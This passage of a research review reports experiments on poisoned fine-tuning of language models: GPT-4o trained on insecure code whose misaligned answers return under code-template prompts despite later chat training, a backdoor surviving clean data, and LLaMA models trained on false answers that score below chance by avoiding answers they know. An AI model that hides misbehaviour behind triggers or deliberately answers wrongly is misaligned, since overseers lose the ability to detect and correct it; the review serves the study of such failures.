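In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured how often suppressed misbehaviour returns when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. They tested each model on eight open questions, with and without an instruction to put the answer in a code template.

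After 10,000 chat examples, about 0.1% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned without the instruction and 0.41% with it. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The 0.41% rate is still very low. If it covers all three training runs, it amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400. These answers came mainly from two of the eight questions, so they could be easy to miss in an average over many questions.

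Later training on chat probably removed most of the conditional misbehaviour too. Dubiński and colleagues got much worse results when they mixed the insecure code with chat data instead. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction, but almost never without it. Clean data also worked much better against Souly and colleagues' backdoor when it came after the poison than when it was mixed in.

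Even so, more benign data did not reliably finish the repair. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the conditional misbehaviour persisted after about 43,000 chat examples. It also persisted in GPT-4.1 and with a different set of benign data. The researchers cite a larger effect from earlier research at Anthropic, where safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests of the model acting as an agent.

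Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data both shifts the model's general behaviour and links bad behaviour to features of the training prompts, such as code templates. Training on ordinary chat can correct the general shift, but it does less to remove the link because ordinary chat rarely contains those features.

A false fact is arguably an extreme case of such a tie. The belief that the capital of France is Berlin affects an answer only when that capital is relevant, and benign data leave that fact out. This would explain why training on correct answers about other things can undo a general habit but not Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals.

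Russinovich's model may have learned something in between, a general habit of falsifying answers that it applies only to hazardous requests. *Correct, Don't Delete* did not test for conditional misalignment, so Epifano's model may have a similar hidden problem.

### Retraining a model that had learned only false answers

In an earlier experiment, Cho (2024, *Unveiling Imitation Learning*) fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter models on about 20,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice, and varied the share of false answers up to 100%. Each false answer came with invented reasoning to support it. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%.

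| False answers in training | LLaMA 1 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 26.5% | 19.7% |

Nearly 80% of LLaMA 2's total drop in accuracy came between 75% and 100% false answers in the training data. A learned rule of choosing wrong answers would explain this, because the rule fits the training data perfectly only when every answer is false. If each false answer had damaged some knowledge instead, accuracy should have fallen fairly steadily. LLaMA 1's accuracy fell more gradually, so the pattern isn't universal.

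LLaMA 2's final score was also below chance. To do worse than guessing, a model generally has to recognise some correct answers and avoid them. Suppose it avoids the correct answer on a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest:

*accuracy = (1 − k) ÷ 4*

A score of 19.7% then gives a *k* of about 21%. This is only a rough estimate, because a preference for certain answer letters could also affect the score. Still, the model probably kept a good deal of knowledge that didn't show in its answers.

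Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on correct data. Its scores recovered substantially on most benchmarks but didn't reach those of a model trained only on correct answers. Cho describes the remaining loss as minor.

It isn't clear whether that loss came from what remained of the habit or from missing knowledge. The retraining probably used correct answers to the same questions, which would make it correction rather than replay, but most of the benchmark questions came from elsewhere.

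The comparison also lacks a clean model trained for two rounds. One round on correct answers lowered LLaMA 2's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 56.1% to 52.3%, so a second round might have lowered it further even without poisoning.
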